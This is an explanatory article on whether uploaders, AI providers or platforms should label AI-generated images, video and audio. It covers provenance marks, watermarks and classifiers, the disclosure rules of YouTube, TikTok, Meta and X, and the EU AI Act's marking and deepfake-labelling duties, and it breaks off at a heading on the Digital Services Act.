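# Who should label AI-generated content: uploaders, AI providers or platforms

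## What AI content labels are and who can be made to apply them

An AI content label is a visible or audible notice that someone made or altered a picture, video or sound with artificial intelligence. On social media it is usually a few words on or beside the post, such as Meta's "AI Info", or a small badge that opens a panel with more detail. Labels spread in the mid-2020s, when generative AI made realistic footage cheap to produce. Earlier laws had targeted particular abuses. In 2019, for example, Texas legislated against political *deepfakes* (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real or plausible people, things or events and could pass as authentic). After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, lawmakers and platforms turned to disclosure of AI content in general. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policies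 of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two thirds had explicit rules for such content.

Rules differ on whether the uploader, the provider or the platform must apply the label. The *uploader* is the person or organisation that posts the content, whether or not they made it. Their duty is to declare that the content is AI-generated, usually with a switch in the upload form (a *self-declaration*). The *provider* is the company that offers an AI system under its own name, and its duty is to mark whatever the system produces. The *platform* is a service such as YouTube, TikTok or Instagram that shows content uploaded by others. Its duty is to check uploads and label any AI-generated content it finds.

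A *mark* is a machine-readable signal, in or attached to a file, that identifies the content as AI-made and that people need a tool to see. A *label* is a notice meant for people. Much of the disagreement over who should mark and label content is about whether and how a mark becomes a label.

### One video from prompt to feed

In September 2026, for the paper *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten AI tools for hyperrealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube from an empty account and checked for labels a day later. One of the videos came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

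When this video was generated, two parties knew for certain that AI had made it: OpenAI, whose computers produced it, and the person who typed the prompt. OpenAI could put a visible notice in the picture, as Google does with the small Gemini sign in a corner of the frame. It could also hide a mark in the file. The researchers found several marks in files from OpenAI's tools, including *Content Credentials*, a signed record of how a file was made, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google.

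Once the user downloads the video, OpenAI can't see where it goes. The company may keep a log of its output, but nobody who handles the video later has to send a copy back for comparison. Any information from the provider therefore has to be in the file itself.

The researchers posted their files unaltered. An ordinary user might first trim the video, add music or splice it between real clips, often in software that discards the marks. That user still knows where the footage came from, but if a friend forwards the clip through a messaging app and someone else posts it, the new uploader may not know and could mislabel it in good faith. Compilations are even harder to label correctly. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake segments inside longer videos, and a person who assembles such a video from other people's clips may have no idea which of them are synthetic.

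A platform usually first receives a file at upload and has no record of how it was made, so it depends on the uploader's answer, any marks that remain in the file, and its own guesswork. The exception is a video made with the platform's own AI tool, because the platform is then also the provider and can check its own records. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all name their in-house tools among the sources of their automatic labels.

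Viewers know the least about a video's origin, and only the platform can show them all the same notice, because it controls what appears around the video. After 24 hours, Instagram and X showed an AI label on the OpenAI video. TikTok and YouTube showed none, although both companies list Content Credentials among the signals they look for. The test used one file from one new account, so it cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a provider can do its part and viewers on two of the four platforms still see no label.

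A provider's mark informs viewers only when someone reads it and displays the result, and EU law reflects this. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July treat the provider's information as delivered when a person decides to verify a piece of content and opens a detection tool, so someone who never questions a video never receives it. The guidelines therefore do not let a professional who publishes a deepfake rely on the provider's mark in place of a visible label. Viewers must be able to perceive the notice without special tools or extra steps.

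Another user can also save the video and post it on another platform, often with fewer marks than before, because platforms commonly strip them during processing.

### How software recognises AI content

The simplest mark is a line of *metadata*, the descriptive data that a file stores alongside the picture, video or sound. The provider's software fills in a field, such as one in the International Press Telecommunications Council's photo-metadata standard that describes an image as computer-generated. This costs the provider almost nothing, and any program that knows the field can read it. But plain metadata works only if everyone who handles the file cooperates, because anyone can delete the entry or write a false one, as Fritz (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission.

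Content Credentials add cryptography. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, maintains the specification and describes the procedure in its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). The AI tool writes statements recording that the file is new, that AI generated it, which tool did so and when. It also computes a *hash*, a short number derived from the content that changes whenever the content changes. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key and embeds the package in the file. A verifier recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

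The verifier can return one of several results. "Valid" means that nobody has altered the file or the record since the signing. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's Trust List. C2PA requires a product to pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can get a certificate from an authority on that list. The least informative result is "No Content Credentials found", which means that either the tool that made the file never attached any or someone removed them, possibly by accident, by taking a screenshot or exporting the file through a program that doesn't preserve them. A missing credential is therefore not evidence that a camera took the picture.

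A valid signature also doesn't make the statements true. According to C2PA, verification covers the integrity of the record and the identity of the signer, not the accuracy of the content. For the scheme to work, the generating tool has to sign the record, every later editor has to preserve and extend it, and the platform has to read it before converting the video to its own format, because conversion changes the content and the old hash no longer matches. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which had opened eleven months earlier. Fritz adds that the records often exceed ten kilobytes, and many image hosts drop large metadata blocks to save space.

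A *watermark* avoids the problem of detachable data because it is part of the pixels, sound or words themselves. An embedder makes tiny changes to the content, a secret key determines those changes, and a detector looks for them. In Stable Signature, a technique Fritz describes, developers adjust the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it produces carries a fixed string of bits. An extractor later reads the bits from a suspect picture, and a statistical test checks whether they match the fixed string too closely to be chance.

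Suppose the string has 48 bits, and each bit read from an unmarked picture has an independent 50% chance of matching. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, about three in ten million unmarked pictures will pass. Allowing up to seven misses lets the detector recognize a watermark after some damage from compression or cropping. With any watermark detector, allowing more misses catches more heavily damaged watermarks but also lets more unmarked pictures pass.

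Above all, a watermark needs a detector that is available to those who have to read it. The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, distinguishes private watermarks, which only people with inside knowledge can read, from public ones. Keeping a watermark private protects its key from forgers, but it also keeps the mark unreadable to the platform that would have to display the label. The Commission's guidelines therefore require providers to make a means of detection available with each mark, and for now let them use their own detector where no shared standard exists. As a result, detection is split across different tools. To inspect 17 files, Rijsbosch and colleagues used a metadata reader, C2PA's public verification site, an OpenAI tool and a check through Google's Gemini. A platform that wants to detect every mark has to do something similar for every upload.

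Watermarks hold little data, so C2PA proposes using them to point to a copy of the Content Credentials stored online. A platform can then recover the record after the embedded version has gone. Platforms can also find the record with a *fingerprint*, a number that software computes from the frames or the sound and checks against a database for a close match, much as a music-recognition app does. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers should in most cases use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark because no single method is reliable enough, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

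All of this requires a provider that marks its output. If the provider didn't mark the file, or someone removed the marking, a platform can only use a *classifier*, software that guesses from the content alone whether AI made it. Engineers train it on large collections of real and AI-made material so that it can tell them apart by noise patterns, facial movements or other traces. It works without anyone's cooperation but needs examples from the generators people currently use. In a 2024 assessment cited by Fritz, the US Government Accountability Office found that accuracy falls considerably when the conditions or the generation method change.

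A classifier also gives only a score for how likely content is to be AI-generated, not a record of how it was made, so the platform has to choose the score at which it applies a label. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos will mislabel 10,000 of every million. YouTube's practice reflects this difference in confidence. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that creators can remove a label applied by YouTube's internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

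### Who has to do what

Existing rules combine the three duties in different ways. China's rules are the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, India's are the Information Technology Rules as amended in 2026, and California's are in the AI Transparency Act. The platform entries are based on the policies that Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded on 8 August 2026.

| | Uploader declares | Provider marks | Platform checks and labels |
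|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Professional users of AI only, for deepfakes and some texts | Yes | Not under the AI Act; a suggested measure for the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act |
| China | Yes | Yes, with visible labels as well | Yes |
| India | Yes, on large platforms | Yes, with visible labels as well | Yes, large platforms |
| California | No | Yes, large providers | Yes, large platforms, from 2027 |
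| YouTube, TikTok, Instagram | Yes, for realistic content (on Instagram, video and audio only) | No power over outside providers | Yes, by their own policy |
| X | Optional | No power over outside providers | Yes, by undisclosed methods |

The EU duty listed under "uploader" falls on the *deployer*, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The deployer is often the uploader but need not be, and a private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it for fun is exempt. A platform that merely passes on other people's content is not a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't let it require them to. The EU therefore relies mainly on providers. Their duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December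 to comply, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

Each duty fails at a different point on the video's route. Declaration relies on a person who may not know or may not care to tell, marking on a signal that has to outlast everyone who handles the file, and checking on a company that was absent when the content was made. Which of them deserves the most weight depends on five questions, most of which researchers can answer by looking:

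1. Do uploaders declare? They are often the only people who know, and they may have reasons to keep quiet.
2. Do providers' marks survive download, editing and upload, assuming that the provider added them at all?
3. Do platforms act on the marks that reach them, and show a label where viewers will notice it?
4. Who can be penalised when a label is missing or wrong? A duty on an anonymous uploader abroad is worth little if no authority can reach that person.
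5. Do labels help audiences? If they do not improve what people believe about the content they see, it hardly matters who applies them.

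## The case for declaration by uploaders: the rules of YouTube, TikTok and Meta

Someone who makes a video with AI knows which tool they used, which parts are real and what they want viewers to believe. Their intent matters because platforms don't require a label for every use of AI. YouTube's current rules, on the help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, let creators clone their own voice for a dub without disclosing it, but require them to disclose AI content that makes a real person appear to say something they never said. The two recordings may be equally synthetic, so even a perfect detector would establish only that AI made both. The uploader can usually also say whose voice it is and whether that person agreed to the words.

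A duty on uploaders also applies whichever tool they use. Marks help only if the provider adds them, and some providers don't. Luma, one of the ten tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, put a visible watermark on its output but no machine-readable mark. People can also run freely available models on their own computers and switch the marking off. A platform can extend the duty to fakes that involve no AI. Someone can use ordinary editing software to place a politician in a room the politician never entered, and no AI company could have marked the result. TikTok's rule covers such editing, and Instagram's rule for video and audio in August 2026 applied to anything "digitally generated or altered, including with AI".

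Declaration is also easy to introduce. A platform needs a question in the upload form, a notice to display and a paragraph in its rules, but no detector or agreement with AI companies. TikTok (2023) announced a switch for creators to label AI content in September 2023, when the platform already required labels on realistic AI content. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok began to label videos automatically from Content Credentials only in May 2024, the first video-sharing platform to do so. YouTube also introduced declaration before automatic labels. When it launched its disclosure tool in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, the company put off penalties so that creators could get used to the process.

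A direct question also puts the uploader on record. Someone who posts a fake without being asked about it can later claim they never thought about labels, but that excuse is much weaker if they chose "No" on a form that explained the rule. The platform can then act on the false answer without proving that the video harmed anyone.

All this assumes that uploaders know where their content came from and are willing to say so. Someone who reposts a forwarded clip may not know. Willingness is the bigger problem, since the audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed found labels on at most about half of AI-generated posts. The platforms' rules try to make honest disclosure easy and deter uploaders from staying silent, but their methods differ considerably.

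### YouTube

YouTube's upload form has a yes-or-no setting called "AI use". Creators must answer yes in four cases:

- AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't.
- AI alters footage of a real event or place.
- AI generates a realistic scene that never happened.
- AI creates music that is the main focus of the video.

The company's examples include a tornado heading for a real city, hospital workers turning patients away, and a match between two real tennis players. Another is extra footage of a surfer in a promotional film about Maui, which hardly anyone would call harmful. The duty depends on realism, so it applies even to creators who don't mean to deceive. Music is the odd case because a song doesn't depict an event.

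The list of exemptions is long. Creators don't have to declare fantasy, such as a person riding a unicorn, or edits that are mainly cosmetic, such as beauty filters, colour adjustment, blurred backgrounds and sharpening. They can use AI for scripts, captions and ideas without disclosing it. Thumbnails are exempt too, although everyone who scrolls past a video sees its thumbnail. Creators must declare edits to realistic footage if the change could mislead viewers about what happened. An AI-generated backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move counts as minor, but the extra footage of Maui has to be declared. Creators have to judge similar cases for themselves.

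In April 2026, YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered realistic content that creators had altered with any editing tool. The current version is about AI, so a convincing composite assembled by hand now falls outside the wording. YouTube gave up one of the advantages of self-declaration with this change, perhaps because a label that reads "AI" would be wrong on such a video.

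At the same time, YouTube made the label easier to see. Under the older rules, it usually sat in the expanded description, which viewers had to open, though a more prominent notice could appear on the player for sensitive topics such as elections, conflicts, natural disasters, finance and health. In May 2026, according to *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube moved the label for all photorealistic content directly below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts, its short vertical videos. Labels for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content stayed in the description.

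YouTube may penalise creators who "consistently choose not to disclose" by adding a label by hand, removing their content or suspending them from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which they earn money from their videos. On that wording, a creator who fails to declare a single video risks little more than a label. To give creators less reason not to disclose, YouTube also promises that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money.

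Since May 2026 YouTube has also run its own detection system. If a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and the system detects significant photorealistic use of AI, YouTube adds the label and notifies the creator. A creator who thinks the system is wrong can usually remove the label by answering "No" in the upload settings. They can't remove it if the video came from one of YouTube's own AI tools, if Content Credentials identify it as AI-generated, or if YouTube labelled it after manual review.

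YouTube therefore gives a signed record or a human reviewer's decision more weight than the uploader's answer, and usually gives the uploader's answer more weight than its detection system. Letting creators overrule the detection system protects people whose genuine footage looks artificial. But it also means that the system works best on creators who forgot or skipped the question. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can answer "No" and, if the file has no signed record, keep the video unlabelled unless a reviewer steps in.

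### TikTok

TikTok required uploaders to disclose AI-generated content before it had clearly defined what the rule covered. When Tubefilter (2023) reported on the new label that August, the upload screen already warned users that undisclosed AI-generated content could be removed, but Tubefilter complained that the company hadn't made clear what counted as a "realistic scene". Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from a non-profit that develops guidance on AI, lists deciding where to draw the line among TikTok's main challenges.

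TikTok's current Community Guidelines require clear labels on AI-generated or edited content that realistically depicts people or scenes, according to a July 2026 copy from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms. In guidelines from April 2024, TikTok (2024) defined "significantly edited" content as material that shows people doing or saying things they didn't, or that changes their appearance until others would struggle to recognise them, which included the use of some face filters. The labelling requirement applies to pictures and sound. AI-written captions, scripts and hashtags are exempt, according to Storrito, which sells post-scheduling software.

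Uploaders can declare AI-generated content with TikTok's switch or with a clear caption, watermark or sticker. This choice makes compliance easier, especially for a video that already carries a notice from another app, but it also makes the declarations less uniform. Rijsbosch and colleagues left captions out of their count of labels because people don't always see them while scrolling and viewers who don't read English may not understand them. TikTok's own labels are all visible without a click and show whether the creator or the platform applied them.

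Some AI-generated content is forbidden even with a label. TikTok doesn't allow AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance or harms individuals, and its 2024 guidelines also banned the likeness of young people and of private adults who hadn't given permission. A person who posts a forbidden deepfake has no reason to declare it, because that would only draw a moderator's attention. A duty to declare can therefore work only on people whose content is allowed, and they mostly aren't the ones who post the most damaging videos.

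A missing label breaches TikTok's guidelines, so the company can remove the content, issue a warning, suspend features such as direct messages or ban the account. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, lists these measures for guideline breaches in general. Users can appeal against a removal.

TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* describes ways of finding AI content that don't rely on users to report themselves. The company searches for clips and keywords linked to known AI content, receives alerts from fact-checkers and other experts, and takes reports from users. Its automatic labels, however, rely on records from its own tools and on Content Credentials. Both require a record made when the content was created, so the uploader is the main source of information about content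 without one.

### Meta

In rules on its help site in April 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, required labels on realistic AI-generated video and audio but not on still images, however realistic. Its examples of content that needed a label included a video of people walking around an outdoor market, a recording of two people talking, a song with AI-generated vocals and a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. A cartoon-style landscape needed no label. YouTube does not require creators to declare that they narrated a clip with a clone of their own voice, while Meta's rules listed AI narration as needing a label and made no such exception.

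Meta relied on readable marks to label AI-generated images. According to a 2024 Instagram help page, the platform would label pictures when its systems detected signs of AI, and users might need to add the label themselves when the systems found nothing. Self-declaration thus filled the gaps in automatic detection for video and audio, but nobody had to declare images. A photorealistic fake image without a readable mark could therefore circulate unlabelled without anyone breaking the labelling rule.

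Meta was also vague about the sanction, warning only that there "may be penalties" for leaving out a required label. Users who complied could not be sure that viewers would notice the label, because in August 2026 Instagram displayed some of its labels on the post and placed others in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

Some of the pressure for firmer measures came from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*, the board told Meta in a March 2026 statement to do more about deceptive AI-generated content so that users could tell real from fake. In May, Instagram introduced a voluntary "AI creator" label that people who regularly use AI could add to their whole account, Social Media Today reported.

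By the end of August, Instagram had renamed its label for accounts "AI-generated profile" and made it mandatory for those that feature an AI-generated person. It also began to reduce the reach of such accounts if they didn't use the label. Net Influencer reports that Instagram notifies the account, which may lose its place in recommendations in places such as Reels and Explore, and that the owner can then add the label or contest the finding. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need this label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

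On 2 December 2026 Meta applied the same method to individual posts on Instagram, which announced the change in "Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content" (see also Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Creators must now label AI-generated photorealistic images and videos, and realistic-sounding audio, that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings. If Instagram detects such content without a label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the creator. The post becomes eligible for recommendation again if the creator adds the label or wins an appeal. Instagram can restrict entire accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Minor AI edits and obviously stylised material, such as cartoons, are exempt.

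Including still images closes the largest gap in the old rule. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that the change took effect immediately, and Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that it covers Facebook as well. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce it well, because *Futurism*, which published the article, had found that the company repeatedly failed to remove far worse AI videos, including realistic depictions of child abuse.

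Instagram now also warns some people before they publish. If an uploaded file contains signals of AI use, a notice appears in Instagram or in Edits, Meta's video-editing app. This helps uploaders who act in good faith but don't know where a clip came from. If a mark of AI use has survived in the file, the platform can tell them about it before they declare whether the content is AI-generated.

The new sanction also suits the offence better than removal does. A realistic AI picture of a market is harmless once people know what it is, so deleting it for lacking a label would be harsh. Recommendations carry a post to people who don't already follow the account, so losing them still hurts anyone who posts for attention or income. The creator can undo the penalty by adding the label. Instagram concedes that "our systems may not always get this right" and offers creators a review, according to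 the announcement quoted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

When YouTube suspects an undeclared fake, it labels the video and lets the creator remove the label. Instagram, under the December rule, limits a suspect post's reach until the creator labels it or wins an appeal. YouTube's approach informs viewers better because they see the notice immediately. Instagram's approach gives the creator a stronger reason to declare AI content truthfully next time, since the post has already lost some of its audience.

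### X and the platforms without a duty

X let uploaders label AI-generated content but did not require them to when Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded its policies in August 2026. The option seems to have been recent, since a UK Parliament briefing from January 2026 had found no specific labelling measures on X apart from Community Notes, the short corrections that users write and rate. X now also applies a separate label to content from its own AI model, Grok.

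X prohibits certain categories of synthetic and manipulated media. Its rules differ from those of YouTube, TikTok and Instagram for realistic, unlabelled content that is not clearly in a prohibited category, such as an invented street scene after a real storm. The other three platforms treat the missing label itself as a breach, so they can respond without first deciding whether the picture misled anyone. X has no such rule, so it must either find that the post belongs to a prohibited category or leave it to automatic labels and Community Notes.

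Unlike YouTube, TikTok and Meta, many social media platforms do not require users to declare AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues reviewed 40 services, ranging from Facebook and LinkedIn to Stack Overflow and pornography sites, and found 361 pages of rules, help texts and announcements that dealt with AI-generated content on the platform. Only 18 of the 40 had policies on labelling such content. These policies varied widely in what users had to disclose, so probably no more than 18 imposed a duty to declare. Some platforms, including X, have changed their rules since the study.

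The platforms without explicit rules for AI-generated content relied on their general moderation policies. These may be adequate for scams and abusive images, which are forbidden however they are made, but they don't help viewers who would like to know whether a harmless but realistic picture is AI-generated.

### How much declaration now depends on detection

YouTube, TikTok and Meta all still require uploaders to declare, but each of them now backs the duty with automatic detection.

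A platform can penalize uploaders for not declaring AI-generated content only if it has another way to find out that AI made it. The threat of a penalty also has to outweigh what creators expect to lose by declaring. The platforms promise that their algorithms won't disadvantage labeled posts, but they can't promise that labels won't put viewers off. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label.

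Suppose a creator expects a label to reduce a video's views by 5%, and expects to lose 80% if the platform catches the video unlabelled and stops recommending it. Leaving the label off is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 5/80, or about 6%, so even a mediocre detector would give the creator reason to label. But Instagram lets creators restore a post by adding the label later. If a creator who is caught does so quickly and loses only 15% of the views in total, leaving the label off is better as long as the chance of detection is below 5/15, or about 33%. The lenient penalty limits the harm from honest mistakes, but it also encourages creators to wait and see if they are caught. Meta's threat to stop recommending the accounts of repeat offenders partly offsets this, because it could reduce the reach of every later post.

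Instagram acknowledges that its automated systems can't identify every AI-generated post. They are most likely to miss posts without a readable mark, which are also the posts for which the uploader's knowledge is most valuable. Uploading one of these to YouTube, TikTok or Instagram without a label breaks the platform's rules, but unless a classifier, a moderator or another user notices, the uploader is as free to leave the label off as a user of X.

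## The case for marking by AI providers: the EU AI Act

An uploader can choose "No" on a disclosure form, but the user of an AI tool usually can't choose whether the provider's software marks the output. The software adds the mark before the user sees the result, so marking doesn't depend on the user's honesty, memory or knowledge of the rules. The EU's AI Act applies its broadest duty on AI-generated content when the file is created.

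There are also far fewer providers than uploaders. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the provider section of the EU's voluntary code on marking, according to the European Commission. The list is not a complete count of providers, but regulators could test the tools of even a few thousand companies, while they could never check everyone who has an Instagram account. One engineering change at a provider also applies to every file its tool produces from then on. If the provider supplies its model to other firms, their products can carry the same mark.

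AI providers can also mark content without judging it. Creators on YouTube have to decide whether a scene is realistic and whether an edit could mislead viewers. If they decide wrongly, the platform may never learn that AI was involved. A provider can mark a video of a unicorn and a fake speech in the same way, and a platform can decide later which of them should be labelled.

A declaration also stays on the platform where the uploader made it. Someone who downloads a labelled video from YouTube and posts it on TikTok has to declare it again, and may not know that they should. A mark in the file moves with the file to other platforms, as long as the mark survives editing and the platforms' processing.

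The drawback is that a mark carries much less information than an honest uploader could give. It omits even the uploader's identity by design. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the European Commission tells providers not to process information about a file's creator for marking, because data protection law also applies to marks.

### What Article 50(2) requires

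Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make sure that people can detect it as artificial. The European Commission treats these as two linked duties, so a provider that embeds a watermark but gives nobody the means to read it breaks the rule.

Output that is only partly synthetic, such as a real interview with one AI-generated passage, also needs a mark. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people use their systems' output in the EU, but unforeseeable or unauthorised use there doesn't by itself bring them under the rule.

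The law sets four tests for the technical solution, by which the Commission means the marks and the detection tools together:

- *Effective*: the solution detects the provider's marks and enables people to distinguish its AI content from other content.
- *Reliable*: it identifies that content accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system can produce.
- *Robust*: it still does so after common alterations, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks.
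- *Interoperable*: marking and detection work across different companies' systems, whichever technique each company uses.

No simple method passes all four tests. Plain metadata is interoperable but not robust, and a secret watermark may have the opposite problem. The Commission therefore applies the tests to the combination of techniques as a whole, so one technique can make up for another's weakness.

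The duty is also heavily qualified, because providers must meet the tests only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission judges feasibility by the technology that exists, not by one company's resources, so a start-up can't plead that it lacks the staff. But no provider has to adopt methods that are still experimental. The guidelines also set no minimum share of marks that must survive editing. If a certain kind of cropping defeated every watermark on the market, a provider could argue that it had complied even though its own watermark failed. Providers have to meet a higher standard as techniques improve.

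### Edits, open models and other limits

A spellchecker and a video generator may both use AI, and a rule that made both mark their output would soon make the marks meaningless. Article 50(2) therefore exempts AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, or don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. There is a separate exception for systems that the law authorises for use against crime. The European Commission gives long lists of examples, including these:

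| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar or translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Replacing a face |
| Sharpening a picture or making minor colour corrections | Changing a person's body shape or skin colour |
| Blurring faces or obscuring a background | Adding or removing a person in a way that changes the meaning |
| Reducing noise in a recording | Imitating a specific person's voice realistically |

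Whether an edit counts as minor depends on whether it changes the meaning, style or intent of the material. Colourising a black-and-white film counts as minor, although the software has to generate every colour.

The same tool can often make both edits that require a mark and edits that don't. A photo editor's eraser, for example, can remove a speck of dust or a protester, and only removing the protester requires a mark. The provider's software must either distinguish between the two edits or mark both. If it marks both, a platform that labels every marked file will label ordinary photographs "AI".

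The Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs such as single words, and data that passes only between machines. Video games and virtual reality don't need marks if nobody records the scenes they generate, marking isn't technically feasible, and players know that AI is being used. These exclusions matter little for social media, where the important limit is how the rules treat freely available models.

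The AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its other duties but not from Article 50, so someone who releases a complete image generator under an open licence must make it mark its output. The guidelines distinguish an AI *system*, which people can use, from a *model*, the trained component inside it, and Article 50(2) applies only to systems. A developer who publishes only a model therefore does not have to build in a mark, though the Commission encourages it. A company that builds an app around the model and offers it under its own name becomes the provider and must mark what the app produces.

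A person who downloads the bare model and runs it at home may therefore make a convincing video that no company had a duty to mark. The Commission probably could not have closed this gap by interpretation, because the article itself refers to systems. Provider marking works best on people who use commercial tools without modifying them, including those who post a fake on impulse, and is least effective against people who plan their deception.

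### Which deepfakes need a visible label

Viewers can't see a mark, so Article 50(4) adds a duty to label. Deployers, the professional users of AI, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Viewers must receive this information by the time they first encounter the content.

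The European Commission divides the definition of a deepfake into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. *Resemblance.* The AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video is highly similar to its subject, though not necessarily identical.
2. *Existing.* The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed. A realistic stranger whom AI invented counts. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.
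3. *Persons, objects, places, entities or events.* Entities here are animals and other living things, so this condition excludes very little.
4. *False appearance.* The content would wrongly seem authentic or truthful to a person who sees or hears it.

The second condition interprets the word "existing" very broadly. The Commission justifies this by the purpose of the rule, arguing that an invented witness to an invented crime can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real witness. In *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the approach as strict.

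Most disputes will probably concern the fourth condition. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant, and photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake but isn't decisive. The deployer has to consider where the content will appear and who can be expected to see it, including children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. Content that would fool these viewers may meet the condition even if it wouldn't fool others. Context can also make content less likely to qualify. Cinema audiences don't expect a historical backdrop to be real, so a scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city isn't a deepfake, but an AI-generated replica of a dead actor generally is.

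Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose deepfakes, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in the opening credits. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, so the ordinary labelling rule applies to a piece that is both informative and creative.

### One flood video, three people who post it

Suppose someone asks an AI video tool for phone footage of a flood rushing down the high street of a real market town, past its well-known church, with cars afloat. The tool's provider must mark the file whoever the customer is. The clip also meets all four conditions for a deepfake: it closely resembles the real street and church, both of them exist, they are a place and objects in a supposed event, and anyone who saw the clip in a feed could take it for real footage. Who must label it depends on who made it and why.

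A news site whose editors generate the clip to illustrate a report on a storm is a deployer and must label the video. Checking by an editor doesn't remove the duty, because the exception for editorial review covers text, not video. The site might avoid the duty by having a presenter explain flood risks in front of an obvious animation of rising water. The Commission gives a similar example of content that isn't a deepfake, in which the presenter of a science programme walks through mountains while an animated background shows the glaciers retreating.

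An influencer who earns a living from their posts must label the clip too, because the European Commission counts an activity as professional if it brings a person an economic benefit on a regular basis. The influencer can comply with EU law by using the self-declaration tool on a very large platform, such as TikTok or Instagram, provided that the resulting label is clear. The rule is less clear for a hobbyist who occasionally receives a free product, since the guidelines don't define "regular".

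Finally, a private person who makes the same clip for fun and posts it publicly doesn't have to label it. The AI Act exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption holds even if the clip reaches a million people, many more than the news site's version.

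The AI Act doesn't require the platform to add a label either, because the platform didn't decide to use the AI system. For the same reason, it doesn't require a label from people who repost. If the influencer copies the private person's clip instead of generating one, the influencer isn't the deployer of the system that made it. Nor is a news site that republishes the clip, although press codes or other laws may require the site to add a label.

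The duty to label therefore depends on who used the AI tool, not on who shows the result to the public. A professional has to label their own fake, but a fake made by a private person can spread through professional accounts and a global platform without anyone having to label it under the AI Act. For such a fake, the Act requires only the provider's mark, which viewers can't see.

### What the Commission changed between May and July

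The Commission first proposed to close part of this gap. Under its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, a deepfake shared publicly could not count as purely personal if it might affect public debate on a matter of public interest. In the draft's example, a resident who made a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it on social media would have had to label it. Deepfakes of the family on Christmas cards sent to relatives remained exempt.

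The flood clip would probably have needed a label under the draft, because public security and environmental protection both count as matters of public interest. The final guidelines omit the paragraph's test of public impact and replace the example of the mayor with personal deepfakes on social media. They also omit a sentence that excluded criminal activities from the personal exemption, though other laws still apply to them.

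The Commission does not explain the change in the guidelines, but there are good arguments for it. The draft would have required people who had never heard of the AI Act to predict whether a joke might influence public debate. It would have applied most often to political criticism, where the risk of punishing legitimate speech is greatest. Authorities would also have had to find and pursue huge numbers of private individuals, a problem that provider marking avoids.

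The argument against the change is that it exempts the posts for which a label could matter most. An unlabelled deepfake of a flood can send people onto the roads, while one of a family at Christmas deceives hardly anyone outside the family. The word "purely" also adds little in the final version, since it's unclear when a non-professional's public post would stop being personal. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so the court could still adopt something like the draft's reading.

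### What the Digital Services Act adds for very large platforms

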